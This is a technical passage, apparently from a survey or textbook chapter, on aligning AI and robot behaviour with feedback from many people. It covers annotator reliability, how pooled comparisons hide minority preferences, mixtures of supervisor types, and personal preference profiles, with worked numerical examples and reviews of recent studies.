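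Cao and colleagues tested this on MultiPref, the dataset discussed earlier, which has 227 annotators. Another AI model judged the trained model's answers against reference answers, with a correction for length. The win rate for Llama 3 8B rose from 36.7% to 41.1%. However, the gains were similar on other datasets that didn't identify annotators, where they treated all choices as coming from one person. Much of the benefit may therefore come from discounting doubtful choices rather than from knowing who made them.

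Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the Dawid-Skene method to MultiPref before training. They then left out pairs that appeared to be ties and gave less weight to pairs on which reliable annotators disagreed. With the same model and basic training method, the win rate rose from 35.6% to 38.3%. Dropping the choices that annotators had marked as least certain raised it only to 36.1%. Most of the other gains were also modest.

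The annotators' average reliability score was about 65%, but this score averages accuracy over three cases: the first response is better, the second is better, or the two are tied. Someone who always recognized the better response but never declared a tie would score at most 67%. Huang and colleagues also found that the lowest scores belonged mainly to annotators who had labeled very few pairs, so a low score often reflected too little data rather than poor judgment.

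### When supervisors share their mistakes

All these calculations count each answer as separate evidence. Suppose the two weaker supervisors in the door example watch the same blurry video and always give the same answer. Their two objections should then count as one, which raises the chance that the door is good from 80% to 86%.

The error becomes much larger when the robot also has to learn the supervisors' reliabilities. The pair now agree with each other at every door, and each still agrees with the best supervisor at 58% of doors. The agreement formula then gives the pair a reliability of 100% and the best supervisor 58%. The robot would follow the pair at every door and be wrong at 40% of them.

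A shared rule can have the same effect. Every supervisor who followed the earlier rule that overlooked glass would get a high reliability score for approving dangerous doors.

### Reliability that depends on the situation

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) points out that the Dawid-Skene model also assumes each annotator behaves the same way throughout. Suppose one supervisor is right about 95% of wooden doors and 55% of glass ones, and another has the opposite strengths. If both materials are equally common, each supervisor has an average reliability of 75%, so their votes get equal weight and cancel out when they disagree. With separate scores for each material, the robot could follow the first supervisor at wooden doors and the second at glass ones, and be right 95% of the time.

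Yamagata and colleagues average reliability over all situations, but suggest that future work estimate it separately for groups of situations. Newer methods make such separate estimates. *E³mo-Bench* estimates each annotator's reliability on each dimension of emotion, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes work that lets β vary with the type of prompt or the annotator's background. Finer estimates need more data, since forty answers spread over eight kinds of door leave only five for each kind. Pullin and colleagues' software includes a version that uses information about the whole group to make each person's estimates more stable.

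Reliability can also change over time, as it did for the Claude Code testers within a single session. Yamagata and colleagues' method gradually reduces the influence of older evidence, so it can track slow changes, but a sudden lapse of attention could end before the estimate adjusts.

### How a minority comes to look unreliable

The most serious assumption is that every question has one correct answer. Suppose ten supervisors each judge 100 doors. They all agree on 60 of them. At the other 40, the robot would save time but leave a small scratch, which seven supervisors consider acceptable and three don't. None of the ten is mistaken about the robot, and all of them would give the same answers if asked again.

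A majority vote approves all 40 scratched doors. The seven supervisors in the majority match that vote 100 times out of 100, and the other three match it only 60 times. After the correction with two imaginary answers, each of the seven has a weight of 4.6 and each of the three has 0.4. The minority's share of the total weight falls from 30% to less than 4%. The robot then treats scratches as almost certainly acceptable, although three supervisors in ten object to them. With a full confusion matrix, the three would be modeled as strict rather than careless, but the majority would still outvote them on every scratched door.

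A careless supervisor who is right 60% of the time would get the same score as the three supervisors in the minority. Repeating questions would distinguish them, because only the careless supervisor would often contradict an earlier answer. The scores also depend on who else is in the group. If five members of the majority left and everyone else's answers stayed the same, the three would outnumber the remaining two and be scored as more reliable.

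In MultiPref, where Zhang and colleagues attributed most disagreements to individual preferences, an annotator who consistently prefers short answers in a group that prefers long ones could easily end up with a low reliability score. Huang and colleagues write that they don't intend their inferred preference to be the only correct answer, but their system trains the model on one winner per pair, so the minority's choice still counts as a mistake. The higher win rates don't address this problem either, because the AI judge applies a single standard for everyone.

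*Judging with Confidence* (2025) avoids this by estimating the share of people who prefer each option. In the scratched-doors example, the right estimate would be 70% approval, which reflects the three dissenters' views. When people disagree and none of them is mistaken, an agent needs to model several kinds of supervisor rather than score each person's accuracy.

Many requests for permission combine a question of fact with a question of preference. If the robot asks for a risk estimate as well as permission, as suggested earlier, it can weight the estimates by reliability without also discounting the people who care most about scratches.

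## Keeping a distribution over kinds of supervisor

Weighting supervisors by reliability suits questions that have a correct answer. When supervisors disagree because they want different things, an agent can instead assume that they fall into a few types, each with its own pattern of feedback, and track how likely each type is.

### What pooled comparisons measure

Suppose that 60% of people value output A at 1 and output B at 0, while the other 40% value A at 0 and B at 10. If everyone chooses the output they value more, A wins 60% of comparisons, and a reward model gives it the higher score. But A's average value is 0.6, and B's is 0.4 × 10 = 4. The reward model ranks A higher because the comparisons record which output each person prefers but not by how much.

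Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for anything that affects people's answers but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who the annotator is. They prove that with hidden context, standard preference learning ranks outputs by their Borda count, a measure from voting theory. An output's Borda count is its average chance of being preferred to another output.

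The reason lies in how developers fit the scores. If every pair is compared equally often, the best fit makes each output's predicted wins equal its actual wins:

Σ σ(R(a) − R(c)) = Σ p(a, c), summing over all other outputs c.

Here p(a, c) is the share of comparisons that a wins against c, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x)) is the standard formula for converting a difference in scores into a probability. Raising an output's score raises its predicted wins, so if a wins more often than b overall, a must get the higher score.

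With two outputs, the Borda count gives the same result as a majority vote, but a third output can change that. Suppose everyone prefers B to C, and the 40% who prefer B to A also prefer C to A. A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C, for an average of 60%. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model now ranks B first, although nobody has changed their mind about A and B. A would still come first if C made up less than a fifth of the outputs sampled for comparison.

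This can happen with real opinions. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) used 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys to estimate how much different political groups value each possible answer. They then calculated Borda rankings for hypothetical comparisons between the answers. Changing how often each answer appeared could change the ranking for 306 questions and the top answer for 136. For half of the 306, shifting less than 23% of the sampling from some answers to others was enough.

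Pooling can also favor a compromise that few people want. In an example from the same paper, a third of people value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short summaries, and the rest value medium ones at 1 and both other lengths at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average value of 1.33, compared with 1 for medium ones. But if people choose according to the standard formula, a medium summary beats either alternative 50.3% of the time, so it ranks first.

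Average value isn't always the better guide. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, but they also describe a hypothetical case in which ignoring strong preferences does harm. Most users of a college admissions chatbot come from high-income families and slightly prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, a US aid program for low-income students. Pooled feedback would teach the chatbot to mention the grant less, even though a minority of its users depend on it.

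Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the two rankings agree when hidden context acts like random noise with the same distribution for every output. Noise in people's choices can show how strongly they feel. If the people in the first example chose according to the standard formula, those who slightly prefer A would often pick B, and A would win only 44% of comparisons. But if every value were ten times larger, almost nobody would choose against their preference, and A would win 60% again. Developers don't usually know how noisy the choices are. According to *The Sign Estimator*, standard pooling can give weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

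Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, even with unlimited data. Shirali and colleagues extend the proof to people whose choices are noisy.

### A spread of scores for each output

An agent can at least learn where hidden context matters. The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, predicts a range of possible scores for each output instead of a single score. In one version, the model gives each output a mean μ and a standard deviation s, and assumes that scores follow a bell curve. The probability that a beats b is then

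Φ((μₐ − μ_b) / √(sₐ² + s_b²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Another version, called categorical, divides the range into evenly spaced scores and gives each a probability. Developers train both versions in the usual way, by making the recorded choices as probable as possible. When people keep making conflicting choices about a certain kind of output, the model can fit them better by predicting a wider spread.

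The researchers tested this on HH-RLHF, an Anthropic dataset of comparisons between chatbot responses. Annotators chose the more helpful response in one half and the more harmless one in the other. The reward models weren't given the instruction behind each comparison. To measure the effect of hidden context, the researchers calculated r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between outputs rather than from the spread of scores for each output. In the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 for the helpful half, 0.77 for the harmless half and 0.53 for both together. In the categorical version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Mixing the instructions lowered r² in both versions, but the figures are comparable only within a version, since 0.53 is the result for mixed data in the first and for the harmless half alone in the second.

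They then used pairs of responses to jailbreak prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help. Each pair had a safe response and a harmful one. The jailbreak rate is how often a reward model ranked the harmful response higher. Helpfulness accuracy is how often its ranking matched annotators' judgments of which response to an ordinary prompt was more helpful.

| Reward model | Training data | Jailbreak rate | Helpfulness accuracy |
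|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | helpful half | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | harmless half | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Bell curve, using the mean | both | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Bell curve, cautious | both | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Categorical, using the mean | both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Categorical, cautious | both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The cautious versions rate each response by its 1st percentile, a score that it would almost always exceed. Suppose a harmful response has a mean score of 2 and a standard deviation of 2, and a safe one has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their 1st percentiles are about −2.7 and −0.2, so the safe response rates higher despite its lower mean.

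All of the improvement came from this caution, because the new models preferred harmful responses more often than the standard model did when they used the mean. The test covered only the reward models' choices between existing responses, not the behavior of a chatbot trained with them. Siththaranjan and colleagues do not establish when the predicted spread matches the real one.

A spread of scores is also limited for a supervised robot because it describes each action separately. The scores can't show whether the people who object to one action also object to another, and they don't help the robot work out which view the person on duty holds.

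### From scores to supervisor types

Supervisor types supply this missing link. Let πₖ be the probability that the current supervisor belongs to type k, and λₖ the feedback profile of that type. The chance of a signal is then a mixture of the profiles:

P(signal) = Σ πₖ λₖ(signal).

After each signal, the robot updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule:

new πₖ = πₖ λₖ(signal) / Σ πⱼ λⱼ(signal).

Suppose a permissive supervisor approves each request with probability 0.9 and a cautious one with probability 0.2, and the two types are equally likely at first. If a supervisor approves one request and refuses another, a permissive supervisor would give these answers with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 and a cautious one with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The supervisor is therefore permissive with probability 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36, and will approve the next request with probability 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64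 × 0.2 = 0.452.

The table covers two more refusals by this supervisor. It uses the earlier formula for the cost of asking, 12 − 9p, where p is the chance of approval. Leaving the door to the person costs 10.

| Answers so far | Probability of permissive type | Chance of approval | Cost of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 0.55 | 7.05 |
| approval | 0.82 | 0.77 | 5.05 |
| approval, refusal | 0.36 | 0.452 | 7.93 |
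| approval, 2 refusals | 0.07 | 0.25 | 9.79 |
| approval, 3 refusals | 0.01 | 0.21 | 10.15 |

After the third refusal, the robot does better if it stops asking. With these profiles, an approval multiplies the odds that the supervisor is the permissive type by 4.5, and a refusal divides them by 8.

For this, the robot only needs to know that the answers came from the same person, for example because they came during one shift. It doesn't need the supervisor's name. It can use what it knows about the types of supervisor starting with the first request, before it has any data on the individual.

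Types also change predictions about several doors at once. Suppose a route has three doors and needs approval at each. A robot with a pooled profile would calculate 0.55³ and expect to get through 17% of the time. But the same person answers all three requests, so the correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.2³, or 37%. A robot using the lower estimate might take an unnecessary detour.

### Finding the types

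Developers seldom know the types in advance, so they have to infer them from feedback. One approach is to sort annotators into groups. An algorithm assigns each person to the group whose reward model best predicts that person's choices, refits the models, and repeats both steps.

Shashidhar, Mishra and Kotecha (2026), in *Exploring Re-inforcement Learning via Human Feedback under User Heterogeneity*, tried a version of this with 21 annotators who had compared summaries of Reddit posts. They described each annotator with 16 numbers learned from that person's choices, used these to form two groups, and trained a reward model for each group. A single model for everyone identified the preferred summary 52.1% of the time, compared with 53.2% and 52.7% for the group models. All three are close to the 50% expected from guessing. The choice of which annotators were most alike also changed when they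 were described with 8 numbers instead of 16, so the groups may not reflect real types of annotator.

Assigning each person to a single type hides uncertainty about people who have answered few questions. A mixture model instead keeps a probability for each type a person might be. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, fit one by expectation-maximization, the procedure behind the Dawid-Skene method, but here it estimates each person's type instead of each door's condition. The program applies Bayes' rule to all of a person's answers to calculate the probability of each type. It then refits each type's model to everyone's answers, weighted by these probabilities, and repeats both steps.

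Their version uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to train a separate language model for each type directly on the comparisons, without first fitting a reward model. In a test based on opinion polls from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, they simulated 1,500 people who each answered 32 questions. They didn't give the program anyone's country. For each country, they took the best-suited model and measured how often it predicted that country's preferences. The accuracies ranged from 71.0% to 76.7%, compared with 68.1% to 75.4% for a single model. The mixture was more accurate for Britain and Pakistan and slightly less accurate for Indonesia and Mexico, but it favored the preferred answer by a wider margin for all four countries.

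Like the Dawid-Skene method, the procedure may settle on a poor solution. Chidambaram and colleagues also accept that preferences probably vary continuously, so types are only an approximation. A continuous latent variable would instead describe each person by a position on a few scales, such as strictness about damage and strictness about noise.

Developers usually choose the number of types by trial. With one type, the mixture is a pooled profile, and with as many types as people, it becomes a set of personal profiles. Adding types lets the model fit the records more closely but leaves less data for each type. A sensible test is whether another type improves predictions of answers left out of the training data, preferably from people who were left out too. Good predictions don't prove that the types are real, because different sets of types can sometimes predict exactly the same answers.

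### What anonymous answers can't reveal

Single anonymous answers can't distinguish a divided group from people who answer at random. An equal mixture of the permissive and cautious types produces 55% approvals, but so does a group in which each person approves at random 55% of the time. Saravanan and colleagues prove that if the right action differs between two such cases, any rule based on these data will choose wrongly at least half the time in one of them.

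Two answers from each supervisor can distinguish a population in which everyone approves at random with probability 0.55 from one in which half approve with probability 0.9 and half with probability 0.2. The probability that both answers are approvals is 0.55² = 0.30 in the first population and 0.5 × 0.9² + 0.5 × 0.2² = 0.425 in the second. About a hundred pairs of answers would usually be enough to tell them apart.

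The robot can learn that types exist more easily than it can learn what they are. Suppose that 40% of supervisors approve 97.9% of requests and the rest approve 26.4%. This mixture also produces 55% approvals overall and two approvals in a row 42.5% of the time, so the robot needs a third answer to distinguish it from the original mixture. For example, exactly two of three answers are approvals 11.6% of the time in this mixture and 17.0% of the time in the original. The robot would need several hundred sets of three answers to detect that difference reliably.

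The problem is much easier if the robot already knows how each type behaves. If one type approves 90% of requests and the other 20%, an overall rate of 55% means that each makes up half the group. *Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) proves that, for choices among several options, total choices can reveal how common each type is when the types' behavior is known in advance and sufficiently distinct. It also proves that with data from three occasions, the behavior can generally be learned as well.

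Linked answers can also help recover average values. If every type judges every pair of outputs, the cases where all types agree are enough to do this. Suppose there are two equally common types. The first values A more by 1 point and the second values B more by 3, so B leads by 1 point on average. Under the standard formula, both choose A 3.5% of the time and both choose B 25.6% of the time. Dividing the second percentage by the first gives e², or about 7.4. Taking the logarithm of this ratio and dividing by the number of types gives the correct lead of 1. Pooling all the choices would give a lead of only 0.45.

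However, this method discards the 71% of cases in which the types disagree. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three types, any DPO-style training formula that reliably finds the average must also discard the cases in which they disagree. They tested the method by adapting the language model Llama 3 8B to simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. It raised agreement with the true average from 89.6% to 93.9% for the reward model, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for a model trained directly on the comparisons. To avoid wasting data, they suggest fitting a reward model for each type and averaging the scores. They also offer an approximate correction to DPO that needs only pairs of answers from the same person.

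### Why two-way comparisons may not be enough

Comparisons between two outputs can hide even very different types of supervisor. Chidambaram and colleagues consider two equally common types with exactly opposite preferences. For every pair of outputs, the first type is as likely to choose one as the second is to choose the other. Their combined choices always split 50–50, as they would if everyone chose at random.

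Asking people for their favorite of three outputs breaks this symmetry. Suppose one type gives outputs A, B and C scores of 2, 0 and −2, and the other gives them −2, 0 and 2. If the standard formula is extended to three outputs, each type chooses its favorite 87% of the time, the middle output 12% and its least favorite 2%. Together, they choose A and C 44% of the time each and B only 12% of the time, whereas coin flippers would choose each output a third of the time.

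Chidambaram and colleagues use a 2012 theorem from economics to show that one such choice per person is enough to recover the distribution of preferences. This requires an unlimited number of people, outputs that vary in enough ways, and that each person's value for an output be a weighted sum of its known features. The outputs each person sees must also be unrelated to that person's preferences.

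The test used three simulated personalities, two of them exact opposites, and one answer from each simulated person. Three-way choices raised accuracy from 51.5% to 58.4% for one of the opposed personalities and from 55.0% to 58.4% for the other, but lowered it slightly for the third, from 65.1% to 63.4%. When the program knew everyone's personality and had plenty of data, accuracy was between 71.0% and 77.3%. Three-way choices therefore helped in the case designed to make two-way choices fail, but identifying types from a single answer remained difficult.

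Longer rankings raise similar problems. *MoPLEx* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which half of people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If each person ranks only two or three of the responses, the results will be the same as for a group split evenly between A, B, D, C and B, A, C, D. The short rankings show that people disagree about A and B and about C and D, but not whether the people who prefer A to B are the same ones who prefer C to D.

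The Plackett-Luce model extends the standard formula to rankings by choosing the top output first, then the best of those that remain, and so on. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that with k types and at most 2k − 1 outputs, there are always some mixtures that no amount of ranking data can tell apart. Distinguishing mixtures of two types therefore takes at least four outputs, and four types take at least eight. Zhao and colleagues cite a study that described four voting blocs in an Irish election with five candidates, and warn that another set of blocs might fit the votes equally well.

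Such failures may be rare in practice. Zhao and colleagues prove that with eight outputs, mixtures of up to six types are recoverable except in special cases, although the limit rules out guaranteed recovery for more than four. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models*, prove a similar result for anonymous two-way comparisons. With two types and at least five outputs, the win rates for all pairs almost always determine both types. Four outputs are too few because they form only six pairs, and there are seven unknowns (three relative scores for each type and the share of one type). Five outputs form ten pairs, for nine unknowns.

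Equal groups with opposite preferences are among the exceptions. The proof also assumes that the win rates are known exactly. If two types are nearly opposite, all the win rates will be close to 50%, and the agent may need a very large number of comparisons to detect the pattern. A developer who suspects such a split would do better to collect more informative answers. *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* (2019) shows that, with four or more options, two types can be recovered if people rank their top three, or if some rank their top two and others make two-way comparisons.

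Li and colleagues found in simulations that two-way comparisons identified people's types no better than guessing when there were three or four types. Their method uses a language model to write more responses, then lengthens each ranking by placing these below the ones people ranked. On two datasets, it improved the accuracy of the inferred types by an average of 43.7% over simpler methods. But no one ranked the added responses, and in a check about one in five scored higher than some of the originals, so some of the new information is wrong.

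### Learning from an anonymous crowd

Kalra, Novoseller and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback*, avoid sorting the anonymous crowd into types. Their method uses the crowd's comparisons to find a few ways in which preferences might differ, then asks each new user a few questions:

1. A neural network turns each recording of a robot's behavior into a list of numbers.
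2. For each comparison, the program subtracts the rejected recording's numbers from those of the preferred one.
3. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical technique, finds the main directions in which these differences vary. The program keeps each direction and its opposite, since one person may want more speed and another less.
4. A new user compares some recordings. Each direction gets a weight according to how well it predicts the user's answers.
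5. The weighted directions form a reward function, and the robot learns to maximize it.

This is consistent with the limits on anonymous data, because the user's own linked answers determine the weights. The crowd's preferences have little effect on the directions, because reversing a comparison flips only the sign of a difference, which can affect the directions only by changing the average difference. The directions mainly describe how the recorded behaviors vary, which is useful if people happen to disagree about those variations.

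The weights also differ from Bayesian probabilities because the formula averages the evidence from the user's answers instead of adding it up. More answers therefore make the weights more accurate but don't push them toward a single direction. This makes sense if a user's preferences blend several directions. The averaging may also help explain why the method reached about 90% accuracy in one task with few questions and improved little with more.

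Kalra and colleagues tested the method on simulated users who each cared about one goal. In a simulated kitchen, for example, one user wanted the robot to open the microwave and another wanted it to move the kettle. The table compares a single reward model, the anonymous method, and a version that had a record of who in the crowd gave each answer. Accuracy is the share of a new user's comparisons that the reward function predicted correctly, and success is how often the robot completed the user's preferred task.

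| Possible tasks | Accuracy: single model | Accuracy: anonymous | Accuracy: identified | Success: single model | Success: anonymous | Success: identified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 90% | 100% | 27% | 33% | 83% |
| 3 | 53% | 83% | 84% | 18% | 24% | 80% |
| 4 | 55% | 72% | 78% | 0% | 5% | 66% |

Leaving the annotators anonymous reduced accuracy only moderately but made the robot's behavior much worse. With three tasks, the two versions predicted preferences almost equally well, yet the robot succeeded more than three times as often when the training data identified the annotators. Predicting choices between recordings is therefore a poor substitute for checking the robot's behavior. Developers must also choose the number of directions in advance, though Kalra and colleagues suggest that future versions could infer it.

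### Planning with several types

Once the robot has probabilities for the types of supervisor, it must decide how to use them. Suppose a new supervisor is equally likely to be permissive or cautious. The regret of a choice is how much worse it is than the best choice for that supervisor's type.

| Choice | Cost if permissive | Cost if cautious | Average cost | Highest cost | Highest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
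| Ask | 3.9 | 10.2 | 7.05 | 10.2 | 0.2 |
| Leave it to the person | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 6.1 |

A robot that minimizes average cost will ask. If it minimizes the highest cost instead, it will leave the door to the person, giving up a likely saving of 6.1 to avoid a possible loss of 0.2. If it minimizes the highest regret, it will ask, because asking would lose it very little with either type.

For reward models, Shirali and colleagues argue for the average. Adding 5 to all of one type's scores would fit the comparisons equally well, but it could change which type looks worst off, and so change the decision of an agent that protects the worst-off type. It would raise every output's average by the same amount, so the ranking by average would stay the same. This objection doesn't apply to the table, because the robot's costs are already on a common scale. Shirali and colleagues also accept that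 the choice is a matter of policy, and that a policymaker might want to give disadvantaged people more weight.

Adding a constant to one type's scores doesn't change regret either, because regret compares two outputs for the same type. Chidambaram and colleagues use regret to combine their separate language models into one. They repeatedly give more weight to the type with the most regret and retrain. In the four-country test, this lowered the highest regret to 1.73, compared with 3.18 for a single DPO model and 3.54 for picking one of the separate models at random. Mexico had the highest regret with all three methods.

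Caution makes more sense when a mistake would be serious. Before working unwatched near people, a robot could limit itself to the autonomy that the strictest plausible type of supervisor would allow. It would then not rely on a trusting supervisor's permission after a stricter one comes on duty.

The robot can also ask a question to find out the supervisor's type. The types must answer it differently. If both would approve a door that is already half open, asking about that door reveals nothing about the type. The answer must also be likely to change what the robot does. In the example, knowing the type saves 0.2 per door with a cautious supervisor and nothing with a permissive one, or 0.1 on average. If asking carried a penalty of 2 and the answer identified the type, the savings would take 20 doors to make up for the penalty. If the cautious type approved just 10% of requests, the average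 saving would be 0.55 per door, and the savings would exceed the penalty by the fourth door.

These plans all assume that the supervisor belongs to one of the known types and stays in it. Suppose someone approves 55% of requests at random. The cautious type explains such answers slightly better than the permissive one, and this evidence accumulates until, after 50 typical answers, the robot would be over 99% sure that the supervisor was cautious and would expect approval only 20% of the time. It would stop asking, although the loss is 7.05 for asking this person and 10 for leaving the door. The robot can detect the problem by comparing its predictions with the person's recent answers. If they don't match, it needs a new type or a profile of that particular person.

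## Learning a profile for each person

A personal profile describes one identified supervisor, who doesn't have to resemble any known type. Its main drawback is that it takes a lot of data. In the simulation described earlier, the campus robot needed about 375 responses to learn one supervisor's profile, so it would need around 3,750 to learn ten profiles separately. It would need far fewer if it used the other supervisors' answers as a starting point for each profile.

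### Partial pooling

Partial pooling estimates a person's approval rate as a weighted mix of that person's own record and the group average:

estimate = w × own rate + (1 − w) × group rate.

The weight w depends on how much people differ and how much evidence the robot has about this person:

w = between-person variance / (between-person variance + sampling variance).

The between-person variance measures how much people's true approval rates vary around the group average. The sampling variance measures how far one person's recorded rate is likely to differ from their true rate by chance. It equals the average within-person variance divided by the number of answers that person has given, so it shrinks as they give more.

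Suppose a group approves 70% of requests, with a between-person variance of 0.04 and an average within-person variance of 0.17. The standard deviation between people is then 0.2, so individual approval rates of 50% and 90% would both be common.

| Person's record | Own rate | Sampling variance | Weight on own rate | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | none | none | 0 | 0.70 |
| Approved 1 of 5 | 0.20 | 0.034 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
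| Approved 10 of 50 | 0.20 | 0.0034 | 0.92 | 0.24 |

Two of these people have each approved 20% of requests, one over five answers and the other over fifty. Five answers are only weak evidence that a person is unusual, while fifty are strong evidence. In effect, the robot adds 0.17 / 0.04 = 4.25 imaginary answers to everyone's record, 70% of them approvals.

The difference can change what the robot does. With the earlier costs, asking is worthwhile when the chance of approval is above 0.22. A robot that used the person's own rate of 0.20 would stop asking after five answers, while one that estimated 0.43 would continue. Continuing is safer because each further request adds only 0.2 to the cost of leaving the door to the person if the true rate is 0.20, whereas stopping would add 4.3 per door if the true rate is 0.70 and the five answers were unrepresentative.

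The robot can estimate the variances from its records. Recorded rates vary more than true rates, because chance adds to the differences between people. If everyone has answered ten requests and the recorded rates have a variance of 0.057, chance accounts for 0.17 / 10 = 0.017, which leaves 0.04 for real differences. If the result is negative, the robot treats the between-person variance as zero and uses the group average for everyone.

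Partial pooling lowers the average error across the group, but it makes unusual people look more typical than they are, especially when they have answered few requests. This does little harm when the robot is only deciding whether to ask, but it is more dangerous when the robot is deciding whether to work unwatched, because a strict supervisor with a short record will seem more lenient than they really are.

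A single approval rate is also a crude profile, but with enough answers the robot can apply partial pooling to each kind of door separately.

### Shared reward functions with personal weights

Another way to save data is to assume that people care about the same few things to different degrees. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, give each person u a reward function that mixes several shared ones:

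rᵤ(output) = w₁R₁(output) + w₂R₂(output) + … + w_B R_B(output).

Everyone shares the functions R₁ to R_B, and only the weights differ from person to person. Each person's weights can't be negative and must add up to 1. The program learns the functions and the weights together from many people's comparisons. When a new person arrives, it keeps the functions fixed and fits only that person's weights, which takes far fewer answers than learning a whole reward function.

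A delivery robot might use two shared functions, one for speed and one for care. A fast route scores 3 for speed and 0 for care, and a careful route scores 1 and 4. Someone who puts a weight of 0.9 on speed and 0.1 on care values the fast route at 2.7 and the careful one at 1.3. Someone with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 values them at 0.9 and 3.1. The routes are valued equally when the weight on speed is 2/3, so one choice between them suggests whether a person's weight is above or below 2/3, but not by how much. To narrow the weight down, the robot needs choices between other routes with different break-even points.

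Some methods skip the fitting step and infer a new person's weights directly. Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, train a neural network to turn each answer into a bell curve that describes where the person may lie in a space of preferences. They multiply the curves together, so that clear answers count for more than ambiguous ones. On a single scale, an answer that suggests a position of 1 with a variance of 1 and another that suggests 4 with a variance of 2 combine to give a position of 2 with a variance of 0.67. The program then puts the most weight on the shared functions closest to that position. *LoRe*'s approach took around 100 milliseconds per person to fit new weights, while this calculation took 0.6. (Both figures leave out the time a language model needs to process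 the answers.)

*One Adapts to Any* (2026) takes a different approach, meta-learning. The program learns a starting point that gives good results after a short round of training on a new person's answers.

Such shortcuts may work poorly when they rely on choices alone. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026) prove in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* that a simple transformer (the type of neural network behind language models) can fail to predict a new person's choices correctly even with unlimited examples. Adding response times solves this problem in their theory, because people tend to choose faster when they have a strong preference. The proof covers a one-layer network that decodes everyone's choices with the same linear formula. In the same setting, logistic regression, a standard statistical method, could recover the person's weights from enough choices, so the failure comes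 from the shortcut rather than from a lack of information in the choices.

### Does personal data improve predictions?

The results of three studies seem to conflict. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Whenever a tool requested a piece of data, such as a passport number for a travel booking, participants could always share it, never share it, or share or withhold it just this once and have the assistant ask next time.

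The researchers then built a program to predict these decisions. A language model received a person's demographic details, attitudes to privacy and AI, and past decisions, along with suggestions based on people who had made similar decisions. It predicted 85.1% of decisions correctly with a full history, 77.7% with a history from one to four tasks, and 66.9% with none. People granted permission in 5,244 of the 7,563 test decisions, so approving everything would have been right 69.3% of the time, which is better than the language model did without a history.

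The study's most prominent figure, 94.4% accuracy, applies only to the 25.9% of requests on which the program was most confident. The test also leaves out both "ask next time" options, which made up more than half of all answers. An agent that chooses its own level of autonomy would need to predict those answers too. Wu and colleagues didn't test a program that predicts the majority's answer to each request, so part of the gain may come from general tendencies, such as people seldom minding sharing their hobbies.

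Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied partial pooling to ratings. The data came from PRISM, for which 1,500 people from 75 countries rated AI responses in their own conversations. Raj started with a reward model trained on everyone's preferences and gave each person a personal scale:

rating = slope × model's score + offset.

The offset describes how generously a person rates overall, and the slope describes how strongly their ratings change with quality. On ratings not used for fitting, the typical error fell from 25.52 to 23.33 points on a 100-point scale, or 8.58%. Fitting each person's scale without partial pooling lowered it only to 23.73.

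These scales can't change how the model ranks any two responses, because multiplying scores by a positive slope and adding an offset keeps them in the same order. So Raj found that the model predicted 68.34% of choices correctly both with and without the personal scales. Partial pooling also made predictions worse for 28.1% of people.

In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) studied choices directly. Their method extends *LoRe* by splitting each person's weights into a part that everyone shares and a personal deviation. It penalizes large deviations, which has a similar effect to partial pooling. It also allows negative weights, so one person can dislike what another likes. To measure the value of the personal part, they set every deviation to zero and checked how much worse the predictions became.

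On Community Alignment, a dataset of people's choices between AI responses, the personal part changed accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. Lack of data doesn't seem to explain this, because there was no gain even among people who had made at least 250 comparisons. Removing the penalty didn't help either. For 60 new people, fitting deviations to five answers lowered accuracy by 1.2 points on average, and fitting them to fifty still brought no gain. On PRISM, a reward function fitted to one person predicted that person's choices no better than one fitted to someone else.

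The researchers tested whether the method could find differences between people by assigning opposite preferences to two groups in the PRISM data. Accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can detect strong differences with as little data per person as PRISM has. It could still miss weak differences or ones that the model represents differently. Even in a fully artificial dataset designed to contain clear personal differences, it matched only about half the users to their own preferences.

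### Conflicting results for *LoRe*

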